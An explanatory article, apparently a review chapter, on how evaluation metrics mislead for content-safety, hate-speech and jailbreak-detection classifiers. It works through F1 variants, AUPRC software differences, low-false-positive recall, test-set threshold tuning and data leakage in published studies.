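The printed 34.9 is the averaged F1, (63.0 + 6.7) / 2. The F1 of averages would be

$$\frac{2 \times 61.4 \times 50.8}{61.4 + 50.8} = 55.6$$

The classifier misses 96.5% of the hateful tweets. A paper that reported a macro-F1 of 55.6 would be arithmetically correct, but readers would probably think the classifier was much better than it is.

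The 55.6 is approximate because every published value is an average over three ways of splitting the data, and an average of F1 scores generally differs from the F1 of averaged precision and recall. For example, recomputing the F1 for the "not hateful" class from 47.5 and 98.0 gives 64.0 instead of the published 63.0. A program that computed the F1 of averages for each split and then took the mean might print a value slightly different from 55.6.

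Opitz and Burst prove that the F1 of averages is never lower than the average of the per-class F1 scores. The two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class, and the gap can approach 0.5. In moderation, their extreme case would be a classifier that catches all 100 harmful items but also flags 10,000 of 10,100 benign ones. Precision is about 1% for the harmful class and recall is about 1% for the benign class, so each class has an F1 of about 0.02, and so does their average. But mean precision and mean recall are each the average of about 1% and 100%, or 0.505, so the F1 of averages is also 0.505.

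The choice of formula can also change how classifiers rank. In one of the paper's examples, shifting a classifier's errors towards one class raises the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. In milder simulations the two formulas differed by no more than about two percentage points, so the problem mostly affects lopsided classifiers, including safety classifiers that flag almost nothing or nearly everything.

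The F1 of averages has the advantage of being fully corrected for chance, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes. With two classes, random guessing scores about 0.5 on it at any base rate, whereas the averaged F1 of a coin flip falls to about 0.37 when one class makes up 95% of the data. The same paper finds it harder to interpret, because it multiplies the precision of one class by the recall of another. The F1 of averages remains in use, for instance in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021), which defines macro-F1 this way. Opitz and Burst recommend the averaged F1 and ask researchers at least to say which formula they used.

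### AUPRC and the software that computes it

To draw a precision-recall curve, a program uses each distinct score as a threshold and plots one point for it. The area under the curve depends on how the program connects these points. Average precision, a common method, connects them with steps. Other programs use straight lines. A third approach calculates the precision expected if items with the same score came in random order.

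With thousands of different scores the points lie close together and the method usually matters little. It matters a lot when many items share a score, and the extreme case is a guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe". Take the worked example at a base rate of 1%. Its verdicts produce one point at 90% recall and 47.6% precision, and another at 100% recall and 1% precision, where everything counts as flagged. Average precision gives

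$$0.9 \times 0.476 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.43$$

A program that draws straight lines, starting from a precision of 100% at zero recall, gives

$$0.9 \times \frac{1 + 0.476}{2} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.476 + 0.01}{2} = 0.69$$

The classifier gave all 1,890 flagged messages the same score, so it has no top-ranked flags. The sloping line nonetheless implies that its top-ranked flags are nearly all correct and that precision then falls gradually. The random-order method also gives 0.43.

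In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (*Genome Biology*, 2024), Chen, Miao and colleagues found a gap almost this large between real packages. They ran ten packages on one set of yes/no predictions about blood cells and got six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684. Average precision generally gave the lowest values, and joining points on the curve with straight lines gave the highest. They estimate that more than 3,000 published studies have used these packages.

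The choice of software package also changed rankings. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the thirteen teams came first under some packages and last under others. In another contest, one of the 29 entries came second or twenty-fifth, depending on the package. Some of the differences are due to faults in the software. One package, PerfMeas, breaks ties by the order of the rows in the input file, so sorting the file differently could change the score.

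Chen and colleagues tested software versions from August 2023 on biological data, and they don't say how many published results on safety classifiers have the problem. But their list includes general machine-learning tools such as scikit-learn, TensorFlow and TorchEval. Naming the package isn't always enough to identify the method, because scikit-learn offers both average precision and straight-line interpolation. They advise authors to state the package, its version and the method, and to avoid straight-line interpolation.

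Guards that write a verdict in words can still supply graded scores. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a guard to a local linguistic context, computes AUPRC from the probability the model assigns to its first output token, "safe" or "unsafe". This largely avoids tied scores. The paper uses AUPRC because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

AUPRC, however, depends on the base rate. Computed as average precision, it is 0.43 for the classifier in the worked example when 1% of messages are harmful and 0.94 when half are. A guard with an AUPRC of 0.90 on one benchmark may therefore be worse than a guard with 0.60 on another.

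### High AUROC with low recall

AUROC avoids both difficulties. It stays the same when the base rate changes, as long as the kinds of harmful and benign items don't change, and Chen and colleagues found that most packages give identical values for it. Its weakness is that it averages recall over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, while a company with mostly harmless traffic may only be able to tolerate rates up to 1%.

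The part of the ROC curve below a 1% false positive rate covers one hundredth of the graph's width, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that catches nothing at false positive rates up to 1% and everything at higher rates has an AUROC of 0.99. If it catches nothing up to 5%, its AUROC is still 0.95.

Real detectors come close to this. *Beyond AUROC* tested four detectors that use a model's internals, each on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreak. The table shows three results on Llama-3-8B, averaged over the families. MTK compares a prompt's internal representation with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. GradSafe makes a similar comparison using gradients (the adjustments training would make to the model). The linear probe is a simple classifier on the model's activations.

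| Detector | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |

At 1%, the three detectors rank in the reverse of their AUROC order. The probe's 41.6% was also the best result at 1% among the sixteen combinations of detector and chat model.

Averages over attack families hide further cases of high AUROC and low recall. One family, SAA, appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. MTK's AUROC for SAA on Llama-2 was 0.942. It caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because most of their scores were almost identical and fell just under the stricter threshold. In eleven of the sixteen combinations, at least one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a recall below 20% at the 5% setting.

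Accuracy can hide the same weakness. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, trained a Llama-3-8B model as a safety classifier and compared its performance with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning raised accuracy, but at a false positive rate of 1%, it lowered average recall from 40.0% to 13.8%.

This happened because reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including those of items the classifier got wrong. In one example, the model gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. When benign items score as high as the worst harmful ones, no threshold removes the false alarms without removing the correct flags too. On XSTest, a set built to provoke false alarms, the reasoning classifier caught 97.4% of unsafe answers at its default threshold but also flagged 17.9% of the safe ones. When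 the threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught none. Averaging the scores from both modes recovered most of the benefits of each.

Recall at a 1% false positive rate can be unstable because it depends on very few items. *Beyond AUROC* set its thresholds on about 1,000 benign prompts from real users, so the ten highest-scoring prompts determined each 1% threshold. On 500 fresh prompts, the actual false positive rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%. A target of 0.1% would need a much larger benign sample. AUROC is steadier because it uses every item.

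AUROC can also help explain a failure. HiddenDetect, another of the detectors, had an AUROC of 0.09 for SAA attacks on Llama-3, which means it ranked almost all of them as less suspicious than ordinary prompts. Moving the threshold cannot fix that. MTK caught only 0.2% of the same attacks at the 5% setting, but its AUROC of 0.918 means its ranking was mostly right. Its developers could check where the scores fall relative to the threshold before replacing the whole method.

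### F1 and recall as headline scores

The case for F1 is that it rises only when a classifier strikes a better balance between misses and false alarms, and that all classifiers face the same base rate on a single test set. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, makes roughly this argument. The company worked in partnership with NVIDIA, and the comparison includes some of NVIDIA's guardrail models. The benchmark's main score is the average F1 over three sets of prompts, weighted equally so that the largest set doesn't dominate.

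The three sets have different base rates, though. About 7% of ToxicChat prompts are toxic, while 44% of XSTest prompts are unsafe. A guard that caught 90% of unsafe prompts and flagged 5% of safe ones on both sets would have an F1 of about 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. The lower score would come from the lower base rate, not from harder prompts. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that F1 doesn't show which kind of error a guard makes, and charts recall against the share of safe prompts allowed.

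Wu and colleagues call F1 a reliable indicator of correct safety judgments. But a guard that flagged every one of their prompts would have an F1 of about 73%, only about three points below the tested guards' average of 75.8%. They also report false positive and false negative rates, which readers need to tell a good guard from an indiscriminate one.

Recall has the same weakness as a headline metric, but to a greater degree. Qwen Guard has the highest recall in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, but ranks second by F1 and seventh by balanced accuracy. Nemotron Safety ranks first on both. It misses 23% of the unsafe items, compared with 16% for Qwen Guard, but wrongly flags about 31% of the safe ones, compared with 46% for Qwen Guard.

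## Thresholds chosen on the test data

F1, recall and balanced accuracy all depend on the threshold. Researchers can try every possible threshold on a scored and labelled test set in seconds. If they then report the best result, it will usually be too high, because the threshold was chosen partly to fit chance variation in that test set. The overstatement can be several percentage points with a few hundred items, but it is negligible with tens of thousands.

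### Why the best threshold looks too good

In a test set of 100 harmful and 100 benign messages, lowering the threshold past a harmful message adds one percentage point to recall, and lowering it past a benign message adds one point to the false positive rate. The Youden index, $J$, is recall minus the false positive rate. Balanced accuracy equals $(1+J)/2$, so the same threshold maximises both.

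Luck affects $J$ at every threshold. If three harmful messages happen to score just above 0.62, a threshold of 0.62 gains three points of recall that it probably wouldn't gain on new messages. Luck raises $J$ about as often as it lowers it when the threshold is fixed in advance, but it almost always raises $J$ for the best of 200 thresholds, because the researcher picked that threshold for its high $J$.

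The effect is easiest to calculate for a classifier whose scores are random. Its true $J$ is zero at every threshold. On the test set, though, $J$ wanders up and down in steps of 0.01 as the threshold falls, and a researcher looking for the best threshold would report the highest point. This highest point is the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of whether one group tends to score higher than another. With $n$ messages of each kind, the chance that $J$ reaches $k/n$ somewhere along the way is $\binom{2n}{n+k}/\binom{2n}{n}$. Adding up these chances for every $k$ and dividing by $n$ gives the average:

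$$E[\max J] = \frac{1}{2n}\left(\frac{4^n}{\binom{2n}{n}} - 1\right) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{4n}}$$

For $n = 100$ the exact average is 0.084, and the approximation gives 0.089. Either way, a classifier that has learned nothing appears to have a balanced accuracy of about 54%.

| Messages of each kind | Average best $J$ | Average best balanced accuracy | Level that chance reaches about one time in twenty |
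|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.158 | 57.9% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.084 | 54.2% | 59% |
| 300 | 0.050 | 52.5% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 51.4% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 50.4% | 51% |

Choosing a threshold on the test data inflates the reported score, and halving that inflation takes about four times as much data. A classifier that is better than chance usually gains less than a random one, because only thresholds near its true best are likely to score highest.

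Medical researchers have measured the same effect on a test that does work. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* compared cutoffs picked on small samples with the best cutoff for the whole population. Picking the cutoff on the sample overstated recall by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 participants and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. The measured share of healthy people correctly cleared stayed within one point of the true value, probably because the samples contained many more healthy people than depressed ones. A cutoff fixed beforehand gave accurate estimates on average.

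With random scores, by contrast, the threshold that maximizes F1 on a balanced test set would flag nearly everything, giving the F1 of about 0.67 described earlier. A second balanced test set wouldn't expose the problem, because the same threshold would give an F1 of about 0.67 there too.

### Choosing models and prompts on the test set

AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. But researchers also choose between models, training runs and prompt wordings, and if they keep whichever has the highest AUROC on the test set, chance will tend to inflate the result. With 100 harmful and 100 benign messages, the AUROC of random scores varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.041. The best of ten independent random classifiers would average about 0.56, and the best of 48 about 0.59. Versions of a single model tend to make the same mistakes, so in practice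 choosing among them inflates AUROC less.

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, compared 48 combinations of safety instructions and filter settings around one chatbot. Abdulkadir tested each combination on 50 prompts from each of three datasets and reported the best combinations on those same prompts. With one filter setting, 38% of malware requests succeeded without safety instructions, and 52% succeeded with an instruction to refuse jailbreaks. This difference could mean the instruction backfired, but it could easily be chance, because with 50 prompts each rate has a standard error of about seven points.

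The results for the two filters suggest a lot of noise. One filter blocked answers with a harm score of at least 0.5, and the other blocked those with at least 0.8. On the same answers, the first would block everything that the second does. Yet without safety instructions, 44% of malware requests succeeded against the first filter and 38% against the second, presumably because the chatbot wrote different answers in the two runs. Abdulkadir calls the work a small proof of concept and warns of wide confidence intervals. The winning combination would still need a test on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

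Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, built a small detector of prompt attacks and tested it on 50 synthetic records. Its F1 was 0.77 at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65, the best threshold in a sweep. On 200 prompts from a public benchmark, JBB-Behaviors, its F1 was only 0.714. The paper takes the drop as a sign that tuned results can overstate performance on new data, and warns against setting thresholds on the final test set. AUROC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, so it can help show how much of a disappointing result is due to the threshold.

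The F1 of 0.714 is also the best value from a sweep of thresholds, this one on the 200 new prompts. It came at a threshold of 0.80, so the F1 at 0.65 can't have been higher. AUROC also fell, from 0.947 to 0.747, and the choice of threshold can't explain that because AUROC doesn't depend on one. The new prompts may be harder. The developers had also compared at least eight versions of the detector on the 50 records, and they acknowledge that those records may repeat publicly known attacks. At the 0.80 threshold, the detector flagged 53% of the benign new prompts. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.667.

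### Perfect recall by construction

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three toxicity classifiers and asked whether mathematical proofs could guarantee that they catch harmful text. The paper reports results at an "optimal" threshold, which maximises the Youden index, and a "pessimistic" threshold, which equals the lowest score of any harmful record in the evaluation set.

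The evaluation set has 100 harmful and 100 benign records. According to the paper, the pessimistic threshold comes from this set. The paper is less explicit about the Youden threshold, but it mentions no separate set for choosing it. For the Llama classifier, both thresholds are 0.80, which would be a strange coincidence if they came from different records. So Kezins and colleagues almost certainly chose both thresholds on the same records they used to measure recall and precision.

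| Classifier | Recall and false positive rate, Youden threshold | Recall and false positive rate, pessimistic threshold | Pessimistic threshold | Lowest score among 10,000 harmful records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86%, 6% | 100%, 59% | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 85%, 25% | 100%, 83% | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100%, 3% | 100%, 3% | 0.80 | 0.003 |

(The false positive rates follow from the published precision and recall.)

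The exaggeration is probably modest at the Youden threshold, since all three classifiers do far better than the 54% that chance would produce. At the pessimistic threshold, the 100% recall is true by definition, so it measures nothing. If the threshold is the lowest of 100 harmful scores, a new harmful record from the same source has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring lower, and the classifier would miss about 100 of 10,000 such records.

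Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on 10,000 harmful records, and each classifier gave at least one of them a score far below both thresholds. They reasonably present these misses as evidence of real safety holes, but some misses were to be expected from the way they set the threshold. The choice of threshold also affects the paper's main results. One of its methods estimates how much of a modelled region of harmful text a classifier is sure to catch. For BERT, the estimate is 55% at the Youden threshold and 100% at the pessimistic one, and the score of a single record determined the pessimistic threshold.

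### How many benign items a 1% threshold needs

The 1% thresholds in *Beyond AUROC* were unstable because each depended on about ten benign prompts. The exact uncertainty is known from conformal prediction, a family of methods for turning a model's scores into decisions with a controlled error rate. Suppose a company sets a threshold on $n$ benign items to get a false positive rate of $\alpha$. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the distribution of the error rate that such a threshold will really have on new items of the same kind. Applied to false positives, it is

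$$\text{true false positive rate} \sim \text{Beta}(l,\; n+1-l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

With 100 benign items and a 1% target, $l$ is 1 and the threshold is the highest benign score. The true false positive rate then averages about 1%, but it can be far from 1%.

| Benign items used | $l$ | 95% range of the true false positive rate, for a 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 3.6% |
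| 300 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

If 1% of traffic is harmful, a classifier with 90% recall would have a precision of about 97% at the bottom of the first range and 20% at the top. A company that had tested the classifier on 100 benign messages couldn't tell where between those two figures its precision would fall.

With so few items, the wording of the rule also matters. A researcher might choose the lowest threshold that flags at most one of the 100 benign items. That threshold lies just above the second-highest score, which a new benign item will exceed 2 times in 101. The true false positive rate therefore averages about 2%, although the measured rate is 1%.

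*A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 items for most purposes, but its worked example has a target error rate of 10%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the error rate as $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, so the same relative precision requires about 11,000 benign items at a 1% target and about 110,000 at a 0.1% target. With fewer than 999 items, $l$ is zero for a 0.1% target, so no observed score is high enough to serve as the threshold.

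### Thresholds frozen in advance

The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on separate validation data. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a typical procedure, which tries every threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 on the validation set and keeps the one with the best F1. Alfano and colleagues also set their probe's threshold on validation data, and the probe reached 5.44% on the test set, slightly above its 5% target. A small overshoot like this suggests that the threshold was not tuned on the test set, because it would then have met the target exactly.

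Validation data help only if they resemble the data the classifier will run on. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set one threshold for each of three prompt-attack detectors, aiming for a 1% false positive rate on 399 benign prompts, and then applied these thresholds unchanged to other kinds of text. The table shows how often each detector flagged benign items.

| Detector | Prompts used to set the threshold | E-mails and tables | Benign prompts containing words typical of attacks |
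|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 1.0% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 1.0% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | 1.0% | 2.7% | 13.0% |

The first column only shows that Biswas hit the target. With 399 benign items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.2%. Sampling error can't explain the 40% rate, which must come from the change in the kind of text.

Biswas also tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a detector. Its AUROC was 0.909 on e-mails and tables with hidden instructions that hijack a chatbot's task, but at the frozen threshold it missed 80.5% of the attacks and flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents. The threshold was much too strict for this kind of text. If Biswas had picked a new threshold on the attack data, the detector would have looked good. That result would have been relevant to a company that can label some of its own documents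 and set the threshold on them, but a company that installs the detector with its original threshold would miss 80.5% of the attacks.

### When a sweep on the test data is legitimate

Sweeping the threshold over the test data describes the trade-off between missed harm and false alarms well. *SelfGuard* (2026) does this for its jailbreak detector in a sensitivity analysis, alongside AUROC and AUPRC. F1 peaks at a threshold of about 0.45 and stays high from 0.35 to 0.45. This shows that the detector doesn't depend on one finely tuned setting, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much if the peak F1 is slightly too high.

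A sweep can also show that a customary threshold is a poor one. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guards on 21,640 prompts and answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Developers usually call an item harmful if its score is above 0.5. For ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. The threshold made little difference for Gemma-3 27B, which tends to flag too much at any setting. The sweep used the benchmark itself, but this doesn't inflate the paper's main results, because the data are plentiful and the paper ranks guards by AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold.

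Some of the distance from 0.5 is expected. As described earlier, Lipton and colleagues showed that when scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it can't exceed 0.5. A best threshold of 0.1 would then mean a best F1 of only 0.2. Both guards have an average AUPRC of about 80% on prompts, so their best F1 must be much higher than 0.2, and their scores for harmful text must be too low to read as probabilities. Tasawong and colleagues are therefore right that testing these guards at 0.5 can make them look worse than they are. Google's own paper, *ShieldGemma* (2024), avoids the problem by reporting "optimal F1", though it compares this with the plain F1 of guards that only answer yes or no. A company still shouldn't simply switch to 0.1, because about half the items in much of the benchmark are harmful, and the best threshold for F1 would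 be higher in traffic where harm is rare.

Threshold sweeps become a problem when the best point is reported as the headline result, and it isn't always clear whether this has happened. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, criticises other evaluations for tuning the threshold separately on each dataset, and applies a single threshold to all 16 of its datasets. One passage says this threshold was chosen on the same predictions that produced the results, by maximising F1 with a false positive rate of at most 1%, but another says it came from data kept separate from the scored items.

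The difference is unlikely to matter for F1. In five rounds of testing on different parts of the data, the best thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, but F1 only varied between 98.5% and 98.7%. It matters somewhat more for the false positive rate. The published figures imply that about 3,260 of the 12,111 items are benign, so a 1% limit allows about 33 false positives, and the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 1.4%. When Goehausen and Sousa compare their results with a competitor's, they reset the threshold on each dataset to match the competitor's false positive rate. They concede that this is "double-dipping" and slightly overstates their results.

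Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) handle the issue better in *Iris Content Guard*. They compare their guard with seven other models, setting each model's threshold so that it flags at most 5% of safe items, and they state that they chose these thresholds on the test data. To measure the effect, they repeated the comparison over 20 random splits, choosing thresholds on four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest. No model's recall changed by more than 1.2 points, and their guard came first in every split. A small change is about what one would expect with 1,716 safe requests and 3,298 safe answers. They also advise users to set thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

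The choice of a 5% limit on false alarms affects the results far more than the reuse of the test data. Ovalle and colleagues publish figures for both 5% and 10% limits. At 5%, Iris Content Guard catches 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general language model, catches 46.6%. At 10%, they catch 88.6% and 87.3%, so a company that can tolerate 10% false alarms would see almost no difference between the two models on requests. DeepSeek catches far fewer at 5% because its scores cluster near 0 and 1 and its ordinary verdicts already flag 8.6% of safe requests, so getting below 5% means giving up many correct flags.

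## Test data that overlap the training data

A test set is supposed to represent content that the classifier has never seen. If information from it reaches the classifier during training, which researchers call leakage, a high score may partly reflect memorization, even if the threshold was fixed in advance.

By 2018, papers on two deep learning classifiers for hate speech had reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on a popular collection of about 16,000 tweets, which Waseem and Hovy had labelled as sexist, racist or neither. Arango and colleagues wanted to test the classifiers on other data. They first reran the published code on the original tweets and got almost the same scores. They then examined the code and found that both classifiers had learned from the test tweets.

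### Word vectors trained on the test tweets

Badjatiya and colleagues built the first classifier, published in 2017, in two stages. They first trained a neural network to sort tweets into the three classes, which also produced a vector (a list of numbers) for each word. They then kept only these vectors, averaged the vectors of the words in each tweet, and trained decision trees to predict the tweet's label from the average.

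Arango and colleagues got the published score by testing the decision trees with ten-fold cross-validation. This method divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until every part has served as the test set. But the neural network had already trained on all ten parts, including their labels.

Suppose a word occurs in only one tweet, and that tweet is sexist. The network can learn to classify the tweet correctly by giving the word a vector similar to those of other words from sexist tweets. When the tweet later appears in the test set, the decision trees have not been trained on it, but the average of the word vectors they take as input already contains some information about its label. Vectors learned from unlabelled text would have been much less of a problem.

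Arango and colleagues retrained the vectors on the training tweets alone and changed nothing else. The table shows the F1 scores before and after, along with those for the second classifier, which had a different fault.

| Class | Vectors from all tweets | Vectors from training tweets | Copies made before the split | Copies made after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96.1 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 88.3 |
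| Racist | 94.0 | 70.2 | 95.4 | 75.0 |
| Sexist | 89.3 | 60.9 | 94.6 | 75.5 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 |

The first classifier's recall on sexist tweets fell from 87.5% to 47.8%, which means it missed more than half of them.

### Copying hateful posts before the split

The second classifier comes from Agrawal and Awekar's *Deep Learning for Detecting Cyberbullying Across Multiple Social Media Platforms* (2018). Besides the tweets, they used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and posts from Formspring, a question-and-answer site popular with teenagers. Bullying is rare in such data. It made up 825 of about 12,000 Formspring posts, and a classifier trained on so few examples tends to label everything harmless. Agrawal and Awekar therefore put three copies of each bullying post in the data.

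Copying posts is a common technique, and it does no harm if the copies stay in the training data. The paper describes keeping them there, but the code copied the posts before splitting the data, so copies of the same post could end up in both the training and test sets. Readers could not have found this mistake from the paper alone.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a random 15% of the items go into the test set, and consider one hateful post there. It has two twins. Both of them are also in the test set with a probability of 0.15², or 2.25%. Otherwise at least one is in the training data, so

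$$P(\text{twin in training} \mid \text{post in test}) = 1 - 0.15^2 = 97.75\%$$

A program could label a post as hate speech whenever an identical post appears in the training data, without analyzing what the words mean. Its recall would be 97.75%. If only hateful posts have copies, it would never flag a harmless post, so its precision would be 100% and its F1 would be 98.9%, which is higher than the published classifier's score.

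Arango and colleagues describe the same program but give it a recall of only 38% and an average F1 of 66%. Their appendix shows where the 38% comes from. With $p$ for the test share, it calculates the probability that a hateful post from the original dataset ends up with copies on both sides:

$$3p(1-p)^2 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p(1-p) = 0.3825$$

The calculation is correct, but it gives a joint probability: the post has a copy in the test set and another in the training data. Recall is a conditional probability, because it only concerns posts that are in the test set. The difference is easiest to see with 1,000 hateful posts, which become 3,000 copies:

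| Copies of a post in the test set | Posts | Test copies | Test copies with a twin in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 614 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 325 | 325 | 325 |
| 2 | 57 | 115 | 115 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Total (rounded) | 1,000 | 450 | 440 |

About 38% of the posts have copies in both the training and test sets. The figure is that low mainly because 614 posts have no copy in the test set, and those posts can't affect recall. Of the 450 copies in the test set, 440 (98%) also have a copy in the training set, so Arango and colleagues understated their own criticism. The error doesn't affect the fall from 94.5 to 79.6, which they measured by running the classifier.

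Agrawal and Awekar used five-fold cross-validation, which tests on 20% of the data at a time, so about 96% of the bullying posts in their test sets had a copy in the training data. Their Formspring results look much as one would expect from this overlap. In one version of the classifier, recall rose from 40% to 98% and F1 from 0.44 to 0.90 when the bullying posts were copied.

Copying bullying posts before the split also raises F1 by increasing their share of the test set. They went from about 7% of the Formspring data to 18%. Even if the classifier's recall and false positive rate had stayed the same, this change would have raised precision from 52% to about 76% and F1 to about 0.53. Test posts with copies in the training data probably account for most of the remaining rise to 0.90, since copying posts only within the training data usually helps much less.

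Dadvar and Eckert (2018) reproduced the results in *Cyberbullying Detection in Social Networks Using Deep Learning Based Models* before anyone had pointed out the mistake. They then applied the method to about 54,000 YouTube comments. F1 was between 0.12 and 0.35 without copying, depending on the starting word vectors, and between 0.86 and 0.92 with copying. They also describe the copies as part of the training data, but they followed the published set-up, and F1 rose so much that they almost certainly split the data after copying too.

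Dadvar and Eckert found the improvement statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.001. A significance test can't detect this kind of fault, because the rise in F1 is not due to chance, and rerunning the same procedure can't detect it either.

The original paper contained a warning sign. When Agrawal and Awekar trained their classifier on one platform and tested it on the others, so that the training and test data could not share copies, recall was very low. According to Arango and colleagues, the classifier trained on tweets had an F1 below 10% on both of the other platforms.

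### Two users wrote most of the hateful tweets

The corrected scores of 73.1 and 79.6 still overstate how well the classifiers would do on tweets by users outside the dataset. Arango and colleagues found that 1,590 users wrote the tweets in the dataset, but only eight wrote all the racist ones. One user wrote 96% of the racist tweets, and another wrote 44% of the sexist ones. Together the two wrote 65% of the hateful tweets.

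A random split puts tweets by both users in the training data and the test set. A classifier can then score well by learning their favourite topics and phrases. Arango and colleagues calculate that a rule that recognised only these two users, and called everyone else's tweets harmless, would have a macro-F1 of 87%. (This seems to be the F1 of averages described earlier. Averaging the F1 scores of the three classes gives about 84%.)

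They then split the data so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets, and had the classifiers label each tweet only as hateful or not. The first classifier had a recall of 15.4% on hateful tweets and a macro-F1 of 43.9. The second, which is the one from the earlier macro-F1 example, had a recall of 3.5% and a macro-F1 of 34.9.

The difference between 79.6 and 34.9 can't be attributed to the users alone, because the earlier scores are for three classes instead of two and the mix of tweets also changed. Hateful tweets made up 32% of the full dataset but 33%, 59% and 66% of the three test sets that Arango and colleagues used. At the original 32%, the same error rates would give macro-F1 scores of roughly 52 and 43, which are still poor, since labelling every tweet harmless would score 40.

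Recall doesn't depend on the mix, so it gives a cleaner comparison. The user who wrote nearly all the racist tweets was in the training data every time, so the hateful test tweets were mostly sexist ones. When the same users appeared in both the training and test data, the corrected classifiers had caught 48% and 77% of sexist tweets. But putting each user in only one of the two sets also changes what a classifier can learn. In one of the three splits, the user who wrote the most sexist tweets was missing from the training data. The low recall may therefore be due as much to the dataset's limited variety as to the classifiers.

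To get more variety, Arango and colleagues limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another collection. With still no user's tweets in both the training and test data, macro-F1 on the new dataset was 78.4 for the first classifier and 75.8 for the second. They also tested both classifiers on a collection from the SemEval 2019 competition, which covers hate speech against immigrants and women. There, training on the new dataset instead of the original raised F1 on hateful tweets from 21.1 to 52.8 for the first classifier and from 21.6 to 62.3 for the second.

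Arango and colleagues present this as a substantial improvement, but F1 exaggerates it. About 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 59.2. The first classifier scores lower than that, and the second only slightly higher. Balanced accuracy fell from 54.2% to 53.4% for the first classifier and rose from 53.3% to 59.9% for the second. Much of the gain in F1 came from flagging more tweets, whether or not they were hateful.

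Limiting each user's share of a dataset is still sensible, and *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, recommends it for future datasets. Checking existing datasets is harder because many don't identify users. Arango and colleagues asked the SemEval organisers which tweets came from the same person. The organisers declined, citing privacy law and arguing that hate speech detection should be about language and not users. But a classifier can learn an author's habits from the language alone, so leaving out the names makes the problem harder to measure without preventing it.

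### When the source gives away the label

Prompt-attack detectors often train on many public datasets, which should make them less reliant on a few authors. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include jailbreaks, hidden instructions in e-mails, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary requests. The main classifier is a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

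The probe's AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. One very small dataset was grouped with a similar one, so there were 17 rounds. The AUROC over the predictions from all rounds was 0.912.

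A fall from 0.996 to 0.912 may look modest. It means that the probe ranks a malicious prompt below a benign one in about 88 of 1,000 random pairs instead of 4. The same happened with probes on three other models:

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Published gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
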